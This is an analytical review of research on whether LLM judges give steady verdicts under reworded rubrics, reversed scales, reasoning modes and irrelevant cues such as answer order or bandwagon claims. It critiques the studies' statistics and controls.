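Llama 4 Scout is the main exception to the idea that newer judges are steadier. Bellibatlu and colleagues call it recent, though Meta released it in April 2025. It came out after Llama 3.3 70B, but its coherence effect of −0.330 is about as large as that of Llama 3.1 8B, so a later version in the same family isn't necessarily a steadier judge.

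Sixteen judges have usable results on all four tasks. If we average each judge's four effects, the five steadiest are Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7 Flash and Qwen3.6 35B, all recent releases with averages between −0.03 and −0.06. Llama 3.1 8B (−0.14) and Scout (−0.16) are the least steady.

The tendency for newer judges to be steadier is fairly strong, but it depends on which judges remain after the noise rule. The rule excludes nine of the 25 judges because they didn't repeat their own verdicts often enough on at least one task. Five of the nine are recent: three versions of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B. Most new models that give stable answers to an identical prompt are also steady under rewording, but a buyer can't assume that a new model will give stable answers. The researchers report the ranking but draw no conclusion from it, because release date varies together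 with developer, size and training method.

### Accuracy puts a limit on instability

"Stronger" can also mean more accurate, and on the tasks with two possible answers, the more accurate judges were steadier. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most accurate judge of factuality, at 96%, with a wording effect of −0.016. DeepSeek V4 Pro led on relevance, at 90%, with an effect of +0.008. Gemma 4 31B led on preference, at 89%, with an effect of −0.004. All three effects are smaller than the researchers' threshold of 0.02.

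Some of this steadiness is expected, because accurate judges are bound to be fairly steady on questions with clear answers. If a judge is right on 96% of items under each of two wordings, its verdicts can differ only on items it got wrong under one of them, which is at most 8% of the total. A judge that is right on 70% under each wording could differ on up to 60%.

The limit doesn't help on coherence, where the most accurate judge, Sonnet 4.5, matched the human score on only 45% of summaries, compared with 35% if every summary had been given a 4. Sonnet's wording effect on coherence, −0.162, is close to the average.

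The preference items are also easier than many real ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only comparisons with a clear human majority, and three-quarters of them were unanimous. In AI feedback training, the same model usually writes both answers, so they may be too close in quality to have an obvious winner. I expect the advantage of accurate judges to shrink on such pairs, because the arithmetic limit comes from items where the right verdict is clear.

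Yagubyan's test of prompts used close pairs of this kind, with both answers scoring above nine out of ten on average. The majority verdict stayed the same under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten for the newer GPT-4.1-mini. A one-question difference is too small to rank the two, but the newer model showed no sign of being steadier. Some of these reversals are probably due to noise.

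### Which judges are missing

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested no OpenAI models because they could reach the GPT family only through a subscription harness that hides its settings. They also dropped three flagship models because of cost, and withdrew Gemini 3.1 Pro because a limit of 250 requests a day would have stretched the run to 16 days. The results include Opus 4.7, but the money ran out before it finished the preference task, and it ran at its default temperature while the other judges ran at zero.

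The results therefore mainly cover small and mid-sized judges. They support the claim that a good cheap model of 2026 is steadier than a cheap model from two years earlier, but they provide much less evidence on whether an expensive flagship is steadier than a good cheap model, which is the choice many developers face.

The safety-judge study by Weng and colleagues doesn't fill that gap. Its one frontier judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had little room to improve on the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini, whose excess flip rate was only 1.1%.

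### Five paraphrases of longer prompts

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied fewer judges and made larger changes to the prompts. They took established judge prompts for six kinds of evaluation, such as dialogue quality, answer correctness and summary quality, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. They combined the prompts with 12 datasets to get 33 configurations, and ran each one with five judges and five wordings, for 825 conditions.

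Human reviewers read the paraphrases for changes in meaning, and a program that compares the meaning of texts gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1. Three annotators also rated whether each pair of prompts described the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests that they saw most pairs as close but not identical.

The table gives each judge's Fleiss' kappa across the five wordings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

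| Task | Kimi K2.5 | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-VL 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: interesting | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Dialogue: quality | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Dialogue: specific | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Dialogue: understandable | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Answer is correct | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Answer follows from the evidence | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
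| Open-ended answer, out of ten | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Answer matches a reference | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The averages don't follow release date. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five models but ranks third, ahead of the much newer Qwen3-VL. Size fits somewhat better. Kimi K2.5, by far the largest of the four open models, ranks first, and Qwen3-VL, the smallest, ranks last.

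However, these averages hide large differences between tasks, and the ranking depends on which tasks are included. The scores of gpt-oss-120B range from 0.15 on whether a reply is interesting to 0.85 on whether an answer is correct. Without the two question-answering tasks, its average falls from 0.44 to 0.31, about level with Llama and Qwen3-VL, and Kimi K2.5 no longer leads GPT-4o.

Kappa may add to the spread. Most chatbot replies are probably understandable, and if a judge answers yes to nearly all of them, a few changed verdicts can produce a low kappa.

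### Some of the paraphrases change the criteria

The open-ended prompts don't seem equivalent, because they name different criteria. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One paraphrase lists coherence, informativeness and the user's needs, and another lists clarity, usefulness and fit with the context. A judge that follows its instructions should score some answers differently under these prompts. In this report's terms, the paraphrases are meaning-changing edits, and the average kappa of 0.28 on this task partly reflects judges responding to the changed criteria.

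The dialogue prompts have the same problem to a lesser degree. One version asks whether a reply is understandable, and another asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend, but a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the second phrasing may set a higher standard.

The correctness prompts are much closer to pure rewording. Nearly all of the five versions require the answer to contain the key facts, including numbers and dates, and not to contradict the reference, and they allow extra detail. On this task gpt-oss-120B scored 0.85, while the other four judges scored between 0.20 and 0.47. The evidence prompts are similarly close to pure rewording. On these, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.90, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.76, and the other three scored between 0.55 and 0.66.

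I think these two rows are the study's fairest test of invariance, and they separate the judges more clearly than the overall averages do. They don't show a simple relationship between size and steadiness. Llama 3.3 70B has more parameters than Qwen3-VL 30B and did better on correctness, but worse on evidence.

### The human comparison

Ten professional annotators rated 650 items under the same paraphrased instructions, with at least three people on each item, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. The judges were steadier than the annotators when run five times on an unchanged prompt, with a kappa of 0.89, but their average fell to 0.40 after paraphrasing.

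The human figure includes disagreement between people, so the comparison favours the judges. But Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was only 0.63 on the same human ratings, and Subasic and colleagues don't explain why the two measures differ so much. The prompts labelled for the human study ask only how well an answer matches a reference, so the closest comparison is with the judges' kappas on that task. Those run from 0.23 to 0.54, so the judges look less steady than people even against 0.63.

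The study's headline result is a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.24. The 0.24 is lower than the average of 0.40 for individual judges, perhaps because it combines disagreements between models with disagreements between wordings. The 0.40 figure is the relevant one for whether a given judge is steady.

The researchers also checked whether rewording changed which of four AI models ranked highest. When the judge graded the correctness of answers, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings. With the open-ended prompts on one set of dialogues, no positions changed, although those prompts produced some of the least steady individual scores. Errors on single items can cancel out when a benchmark averages over many answers, so stable rankings are much less reassuring for someone who trains on each label than for someone who ranks models.

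### Does the instability persist in newer GPT models?

Subasic and colleagues claim that sensitivity to paraphrasing is universal across older and frontier models. They base this on a test of GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 on 400 examples from three datasets, with five prompts each. Agreement between the two models (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. They conclude that both models struggle equally with summaries.

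These numbers measure how often the two models agree with each other, not how often each agrees with itself across wordings. If each model's score for a given summary stayed the same under all five wordings, but GPT-5.1 was consistently one point stricter, the models would rarely agree even though both were perfectly invariant. They could also match under every wording while both changed half their verdicts whenever the wording changed, in which case perfect agreement would hide the fact that neither was steady.

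GPT-5.1's own kappa across the five wordings would settle the question, but Subasic and colleagues don't report it in the results or appendices. They describe the comparison as preliminary.

The kappa of 0.82 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is an indirect hint that GPT-5.1 also changed some verdicts when the wording changed. It means the two models disagreed 18% as often as chance would predict. If GPT-5.1 had never changed a verdict, GPT-4o would have disagreed with the same fixed set of verdicts at only 18% of the chance rate under every wording. Its verdicts under any two wordings could then have differed at no more than about 36% of the chance rate. But in the main experiment, GPT-4o's kappas between wordings were 0.47 and 0.55 on the two question-answering tasks, so its verdicts differed at 53% and 45% of the chance rate.

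So either GPT-5.1 changed its verdicts along with GPT-4o, or the 400 examples were easier than those in the main experiment. The calculation also assumes that chance agreement was similar in both sets of examples and that the researchers compared the models one prompt at a time. It is slight evidence that GPT-5.1 is sensitive too, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is less sensitive than GPT-4o.

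### Studies that hold the judge or the rubric fixed

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared several scoring methods built around one judge, GPT-4o-mini, using three versions of each rubric: the original, one with the criteria in reverse order, and one with new wording. The paper's own method, RULERS, converts the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusts the distribution of scores afterwards. Its scores were generally stable, while scores from methods that relied more directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more. The differences between methods were smaller for short, simple rubrics. With only one judge, the experiment can't show an effect of size, but it does show that the software around a model can change how sensitive its scores are to changes in the rubric.

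In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu kept the rubrics fixed and altered the answers on two benchmarks that grade with rubrics, HealthBench and WildBench. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted some at random or added irrelevant ones. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often more than 35% of sentences had to change before the score dropped by a quarter. An unchanged score in this test may mean that the grader missed a flaw in the answer, so it isn't evidence that the grader would be steady if the rubric were reworded.

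## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge steadier?

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, two of the steadiest judges in JudgeSense, are reasoning models. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a reasoning model, often gave different coherence scores when the same prompt was repeated. So reasoning might explain some of the steadiness of newer judges, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will be steady.

There is decent evidence that reasoning makes small judges more accurate and harder to mislead with irrelevant cues. There is very little on whether it protects a judge from a reworded rubric, and the closest thing to a matched test found no benefit. Claims about "reasoning judges" usually rest on one of four comparisons:

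- The same model with thinking turned on or off. Almost nothing else changes, so this is the cleanest comparison.
- The same model at low or medium reasoning effort. Both versions think, so this can't show what thinking adds.
- A reasoning model against a different model that doesn't reason. The two may also differ in size, age and developer.
- A judge whose developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to teach it to reason about verdicts or to apply whatever policy it receives. This changes what the model knows about judging as well as whether it thinks first.

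### What written reasoning could change

A judge that reasons first can go through the criteria one at a time, while one that answers immediately has to turn the whole rubric into one word or number. With the customer-service rubric from earlier, the reasoning judge could write that the rule forbids revealing personal details, that a first name is a personal detail, and that any violation counts. It would probably write much the same notes whether the rubric used "must not reveal" or "is prohibited from revealing", and its verdict would follow from them.

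But the wording also affects which notes the judge writes. If $t$ is the written reasoning, $r$ the rubric, $x$ the answer and $v$ the verdict, then

$$P(v \mid r, x) = \sum_t P(t \mid r, x)\, P(v \mid t, r, x)$$

Rewording the rubric can change both factors. This does no harm when every likely line of reasoning leads to the same verdict. On a borderline answer, some lines of reasoning lead to SAFE and others to UNSAFE, so a phrase that makes the judge focus on severity, for example, could change the verdict.

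Checking each criterion can also add noise. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, any violation fails the answer, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation on each criterion. The judge would then fail an answer with no violations about 18% of the time. A judge that went by its overall impression wouldn't accumulate errors like this, though it might miss real violations.

Reasoning can even lead a judge to abandon a correct first impression. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer, then read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. By their account, the model began with its own evaluation, considered the claim, and then revised its criteria until they supported the majority. Their account is based on selected transcripts, so it illustrates this failure but doesn't show how common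 it is.

### Thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) as judges, using the same prompt with thinking on and off. The models chose between two answers on RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better answer in each pair. Its "Chat Hard" subset contains the more difficult chat comparisons.

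| Accuracy | 0.6B off | 0.6B on | 1.7B off | 1.7B on | 4B off | 4B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64% | 83% | 86% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Chat Hard | 45% | 47% | 47% | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Safety | 48% | 48% | 72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 70% | 66% | 87% | 77% | 96% |

Thinking helped most on the reasoning questions, raising accuracy by about 20 points at every model size. It barely improved safety accuracy at the two smaller sizes. The 0.6B model scored below chance on Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking, so a model needs some ability already for thinking to help.

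Thinking does more than average out noise. Asking the 4B model three times without thinking and combining the verdicts raised its accuracy on Chat Hard from 60% to 62%. Thinking raised it from 60% to 79% and needed less computation.

Jayarao and colleagues measured steadiness by altering the prompts of 1,000 examples and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They report this only for the 4B model.

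| Test | What changed | Same verdict, thinking off | Same verdict, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Bandwagon | A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Identity | A label naming the author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Diversity | A label giving the author's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Random | A sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
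| Verbosity | A longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | | 85.3% | 91.1% |

The claim that thinking judges are about 91% consistent and other judges about 85% comes from the averages. None of the six tests included a rubric. The prompts contained a question, two answers and, in four of the tests, an added sentence. The tests measured how well judges resist irrelevant cues, which is a different skill from recognizing that two phrasings of a criterion mean the same thing.

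Even as a result about cues, it is hard to separate from noise. The researchers didn't rerun the unchanged prompts, and they sampled at temperature 0.7 with thinking off and 0.6 with thinking on. The sentence about the animal shelter gives a rough baseline, because it has no bearing on which answer is better. It changed 10.8% of verdicts with thinking off and 6.2% with thinking on. The bandwagon claim changed 2.6 points more than that with thinking off and 2.0 points more with thinking on. So most of the thinking judge's advantage against the bandwagon claim also appeared against a sentence about feeding dogs. (The shelter sentence does praise one of the assistants, so it isn't a perfectly neutral baseline.)

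Thinking looks more helpful on the position test. With thinking off, swapping the answers changed 5.8 points more verdicts than the shelter sentence did, and this difference fell to 2.5 points with thinking on.

Gains in steadiness also tend to follow gains in accuracy. On the reasoning questions, consistency under swapped positions rose from 76% to 96%, almost exactly matching the rise in accuracy. On the easy chat questions, accuracy barely moved and consistency was 95.25% both with and without thinking. A judge that is nearly always right can't change its verdict often. On Chat Hard, when the prompt named the answer's author, the judge was slightly less consistent with thinking (83.7%) than without it (85.7%), so the paper's description of a consistent improvement across every category is slightly too strong.

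Turning thinking on between two rounds of labelling is likely to change some labels even if the rubric stays the same. On Chat Hard, exactly one of the two modes was right on 26% of items, so their verdicts differed there. The figure was 18% for reasoning, 9% for safety and 4% for ordinary chat. In most of these cases the thinking mode was right, but on 4% of Chat Hard items only the mode without thinking was.

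### A rubric did more than thinking on safety questions

Jayarao and colleagues also gave the non-thinking judges a written rubric for each type of question. On safety, the rubric raised the 4B model from 84% to 95% and the 1.7B model from 72% to 84%, well above what thinking achieved. They describe rubrics as better for safety at every size, but the 0.6B model fell from 48% to 44% with one.

The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset, and these rubrics contained strong hints about the correct answers. The rubric for a set of harmful requests, for example, includes the rule that every prompt in the set must be refused. A judge that follows this rule has most of what it needs to pick the right answer. The gain is therefore better evidence that a small judge can follow a clear instruction than that it can apply a general safety policy.

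They report no results for a judge with both a rubric and thinking. Testing that combination would have shown whether thinking helps a judge apply written criteria. It is also the setup a developer would use for a reasoning judge in AI feedback training.

### Low and medium effort

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* has the largest comparison of reasoning effort. Its ten judges are gpt-oss-120B, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. Each marked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The judge saw the question, the answer and the correct solution, and had to return "true" or "false".

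The researchers combined the ten models with three prompts and two effort levels, low and medium, for a total of 60 designs. They also measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it passed a wrong answer rather than failing a right one.

| | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Mistakes in 18,000 verdicts | 623 | 644 |
| Leniency | 69.2% | 66.9% |

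Changing the reasoning effort switched 2.0% of verdicts. The paper concludes that effort affects neither accuracy nor leniency, and recommends low effort along with other cheap settings.

The switches caused by effort were not statistically significant because they mostly cancelled out. With two settings, Cochran's Q tests whether verdicts moved more in one direction than the other, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that switches were rare. Changing the amount of detail in the prompt switched 2.5% of verdicts, only slightly more than effort did, but that result was highly significant because most of the switches went from "true" to "false". Each switch caused by effort would still change a training label.

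The researchers didn't repeat the same design, so noise could account for the whole 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with itself three times as often in the safety-judge study.

The 2.0% also depends on how easy the answers were to judge. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so no verdict on those could switch. Changing the effort switched about 7% of verdicts on the other 171, and 13.5% on the 47 most contested. Some of that increase is expected, because the researchers sorted the answers by how much the same judges disagreed about them. Still, pairs of answers in AI feedback training are often close, so the higher figures may be more relevant to training labels than the 2.0%.

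The average of the ten judges also hides changes in individual judges, which matter to anyone lowering the effort on just one. At medium effort, Qwen3.8 27B made 49 mistakes, passing 38 wrong answers and failing 11 right ones. At low effort it became stricter and made 56 mistakes, passing 28 wrong answers and failing 28 right ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more lenient at low effort. These counts are small, and each answer appears under three prompts, so some of the changes are probably due to chance.

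The study has no control without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helps. The judge also has the correct solution in front of it, which leaves little to reason about. Thinking helped most in the Qwen3 study, where the judge had to work out for itself which answer was better.

The accuracy figures also mostly measure agreement with other reasoning judges. For 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, and the researchers took that answer as the truth. They settled the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the designs share therefore counts as correct at both levels of effort.

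### A longer prompt made the judges stricter

The same study varied how detailed the judge's prompt was. The basic prompt gives minimal instructions, the short one adds guidance and four examples, and the long one adds detailed principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 73.3% with the short one and 52.4% with the long one.

| Out of 12,000 verdicts | Basic prompt | Long prompt |
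|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | about 330 | about 249 |
| Right answers failed | about 76 | about 226 |
| All mistakes | 406 | 475 |

The long prompt prevented about 80 wrong passes but caused about 150 wrong failures, so the drop in leniency came more from new errors than from corrected ones.

This edit changed the prompt's meaning. Under the long prompt, the judge must fail an answer for one critical error even if the final result looks plausible, and must check that the reasoning behind a matching result is sound. The basic prompt has neither condition, so some of the 150 extra "mistakes" may be cases where judges correctly applied a stricter rule. Two-thirds of the designs that set the majority verdict used the less detailed prompts, so a judge that followed the long one could easily end up in the minority.

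The added criteria affected some reasoning models much more than others. On the 124 answers where nearly all designs agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 1 mistake with the basic prompt to 41 with the long one, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 1 to 44. Kimi K3 went from 1 to 2, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 8 to 7. All of Terra's mistakes were right answers that it failed. Either Terra and DeepSeek applied the new conditions more literally than Kimi and Sonnet, or they found faults that weren't there. It isn't possible to tell which from the published verdict counts.

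*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* also states that the low-effort versions share the prompt sensitivities of the default versions. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether less thinking makes a judge more sensitive to its instructions. But the results for each prompt pool the two levels of effort, so the paper doesn't show separately how much leniency fell at low and medium effort. The similar overall numbers make the claim plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it.

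### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

Wang and colleagues used a better control than most model comparisons do. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and R1-70b with Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek had retrained on reasoning to make R1-70b. The models judged four sets of human preferences and four sets of factual multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added either a false claim that most people backed a wrong answer or a fake citation supporting one, and measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

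Averaging the four datasets in each group gives the following.

| Cue and type of data | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70b (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, preferences | 67% | 77% | 61% | 67% |
| Majority claim, facts | 81% | 88% | 76% | 61% |
| Fake authority, preferences | 91% | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| Fake authority, facts | 55% | 80% | 55% | 39% |

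R1 was steadier than V3 in three rows and about as steady in the other. R1-70b was steadier than Llama in only one row and much less steady on facts. Retraining a model on another model's reasoning evidently doesn't make it as steady as R1.

In the paper's matched pairs, R1 resisted the majority claim better than V3 on all four preference datasets, and R1-70b did better than Llama on three. The paper nonetheless concludes that reasoning models showed no improvement on preference data, probably because GPT-4o, which doesn't reason, kept 90% of its verdicts, more than any other judge. But GPT-4o has no reasoning counterpart in the experiment, so its result doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

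R1's higher accuracy probably explains much of its steadiness on facts. In the majority test, R1 answered 92% of the mathematics questions correctly when no claim was added, compared with 56% for V3.

The R1-70b results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions before any cue was 37% in the majority test and 57% in the authority test, although both tests should have used the same kind of question under the same conditions. The researchers averaged three runs at temperature 0.7 but didn't subtract noise, so R1-70b may look easier to mislead than it is.

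Wang and colleagues also describe two weaknesses specific to reasoning judges, one of which is a preference for whichever answer comes later. Their results on the preference data don't support treating this bias as specific to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 picked the better answer 89% of the time when it came second and 55% when it came first, a gap of about 35 points. For R1 the figures were 81% and 70%, a gap of 11 points.

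They call the other weakness superficial reflection bias. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers made the judges favour the later one, as though it were a considered revision of the first. They attribute this to training that rewards text that looks like reasoning. That's reasonable, but a later benchmark found the same weakness in models that don't reason.

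### A broader benchmark of misleading cues

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built that benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. It has 4,504 pairs of answers and twelve disturbances. Some make the worse answer longer, more confident or better formatted. Others change the order, add a majority claim, or attach a gender or race to an author. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong, so lower is better.

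The phrase about thinking it over turned 11.4% of R1's correct verdicts wrong and 8.5% of those from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The rate was 8.7% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which the researchers don't count as a reasoning model, and 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that doesn't reason.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning ability makes judges less biased, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

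| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Number, correct to wrong | Number, wrong to correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 203 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 886 | 416 | 470 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 969 |

The non-reasoning judges that did badly are small or old. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a non-reasoning model that is neither, almost ties with o4-mini and R1, and the 95% confidence intervals of the three overlap heavily. Model strength seems to matter more here than reasoning.

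The last column removes noise in a way the researchers don't. If a judge's verdict on a pair varies at random, it is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so subtracting one count from the other leaves the net effect of the disturbance. By this measure, the effect on Kimi-K2 is about the same as on Claude, and the effect on R1 and o4-mini is about twice as large. Effects in opposite directions can cancel, however, so a low difference doesn't prove that a judge is steady on every test.

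Kimi-K2's one clear weakness is its sensitivity to the order of the answers. Swapping them turned 25.4% of its correct verdicts wrong, against 7.9% for R1 and 9.1% for o4-mini. Without this test, Kimi-K2's overall score would be about 10.8%, better than R1's 12.3% and o4-mini's 12.7%. Thinking helped the Qwen3 judge beyond the rough baseline on answer order, and R1's clearest improvement over V3 was on the same test. Order may be the one irrelevant feature that reasoning reliably makes judges less sensitive to, perhaps because a judge that examines each answer in turn relies less on which it read last.

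All twelve disturbances leave the grading instructions alone, so JudgeBiasBench has the same limit as the Qwen3 tests.

### Two wording tests that include reasoning models

JudgeSense does reword the instructions, and it includes a pair of judges that come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. Mistral Small is a general model, and Magistral Small is the reasoning model that the company Mistral derived from the same line. These are their wording effects.

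| Task | Mistral Small | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.114 | −0.140 |
| Coherence | −0.126 | −0.124 |
| Relevance | −0.114 | −0.088 |
| Average | −0.118 | −0.117 |

The reasoning model was slightly worse on factuality, slightly better on relevance and the same on coherence. Each gap was 0.026, or six or seven items out of 250, which is within sampling error. On this evidence, reasoning training made no difference to how the judge handled rewording.

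Magistral and Mistral Small are closely matched, but the comparison isn't fully controlled. Mistral has updated both lines several times, and the names alone aren't enough to tell whether the two judges came from the same release of Mistral Small. If the Magistral model was built on an older release, that could mask some benefit of reasoning, though a large benefit would probably still have shown up on at least two of the three tasks.

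The paraphrasing study by Subasic and colleagues found a more favourable result for reasoning, but with a weaker control. It compared gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are not reasoning models. On the correctness and evidence prompts, which come closest to pure rewording, gpt-oss-120B was clearly steadier than both.

That advantage disappeared on the four dialogue tasks, where the average kappa was 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Llama. Reasoning may help when a rubric sets conditions a judge can check, such as whether the answer contains the right dates, but do little when the judge must decide whether a reply is interesting. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation, since thinking helped most on questions with a checkable answer. But it is still a guess, because gpt-oss-120B also differs from GPT-4o and Llama in developer, training data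 and release date.

### Judges trained to reason about verdicts

Instead of using a general reasoning model, a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a judge. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward when the verdict is right. Zhou and colleagues used this method to make judges resist misleading cues. They built pairs in which the worse answer had an appealing feature, such as extra length or a confident tone, so the judge had to ignore that feature to earn the reward. They report that this reduced bias while mostly preserving general judging ability.

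Fine-tuning a model to judge doesn't guarantee steadier verdicts. In the benchmark, two older models fine-tuned for judging, JudgeLM-7B and Prometheus-7B, lost 31.6% and 42.4% of their correct verdicts to the disturbances, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 26.9%.

No published study appears to have tested the effect of changing only the rubric's wording on judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason about verdicts, or on judges trained to apply a policy supplied with each request. The results for general reasoning models may not apply to these judges, because what such a judge learns depends on how the rubric varied during its training.

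If every training example comes with the same rubric, the judge can earn its reward by learning which answers pass, without using the rubric. Its steadiness under rewording would then come from ignoring the rubric. Training on many policies, with labels that change when the policy does, rewards the judge for using the text. Adding reworded copies of each policy with unchanged labels would teach it which differences to disregard. Training on only the reworded copies would reward it for ignoring all edits, including those that change the policy's meaning.

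## Do stronger judges follow the scale's definitions or its numbers?

Paraphrasing a rubric can't identify a judge that ignores it, but the scale reversal that Kim and colleagues use can identify some of these judges. When 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, a good judge changes its scores but not its assessments of quality. A reversed score $s$ converts back to $6 - s$ on a five-point scale and to $11 - s$ on a ten-point one.

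Suppose two judges both give an excellent summary a 5 on the standard scale.

| Judge | Standard scale | Reversed scale | After conversion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the definitions | 5 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Still excellent |
| Keeps its usual number | 5 | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Now very poor |

On a five-point scale, the test can't distinguish a judge that follows the definitions from one that follows the numbers if both score a summary 3, because reversing the scale leaves 3 unchanged (6 − 3 = 3). A ten-point scale has no middle number, so a judge that keeps its number after the reversal always changes its verdict.

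Reversing the scale catches judges that ignore the definitions of the scores, but a judge could pass without applying the rest of the rubric. It could grade by its own standard of quality and still give excellent answers a 1, as the reversed scale requires.

The reversed prompt may also contradict itself. The prompts tell the judge to give a 5 only when it can hardly find a flaw, and a 4 or below for even a minor one. Kim and colleagues say that the two versions differ only in the score scale. If this line kept its old numbers in the reversed version, it contradicted the reversed scale, and some of the measured effect comes from that contradiction.

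### Seven judges on five benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran seven judges on five benchmarks. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, which the judges scored for coherence, consistency with the source and relevance. BiGGen-Bench has 2,780 responses and a separate rubric for each question. The other three benchmarks have known or preferred winners, but the judges scored each answer separately.

The table shows the deficit, meaning the agreement lost through reversal beyond what the judge loses by repeating the standard prompt.

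| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
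| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 34 are above zero and 30 are above 0.02, the margin that Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval also excludes zero. The one zero is for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, where its scores matched 73% of the time both after reversal and when nothing changed. GPT-5.4 therefore had no measurable preference for a direction there, but its scores were noisy rather than steady.

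Gemma 4 31B's rank among the judges depends heavily on the noise correction. On SummEval, it ranks second of the seven by raw agreement, just behind GPT-5.4, but sixth by deficit. On MT-Bench, it has the highest raw agreement, 0.623, and also the largest deficit.

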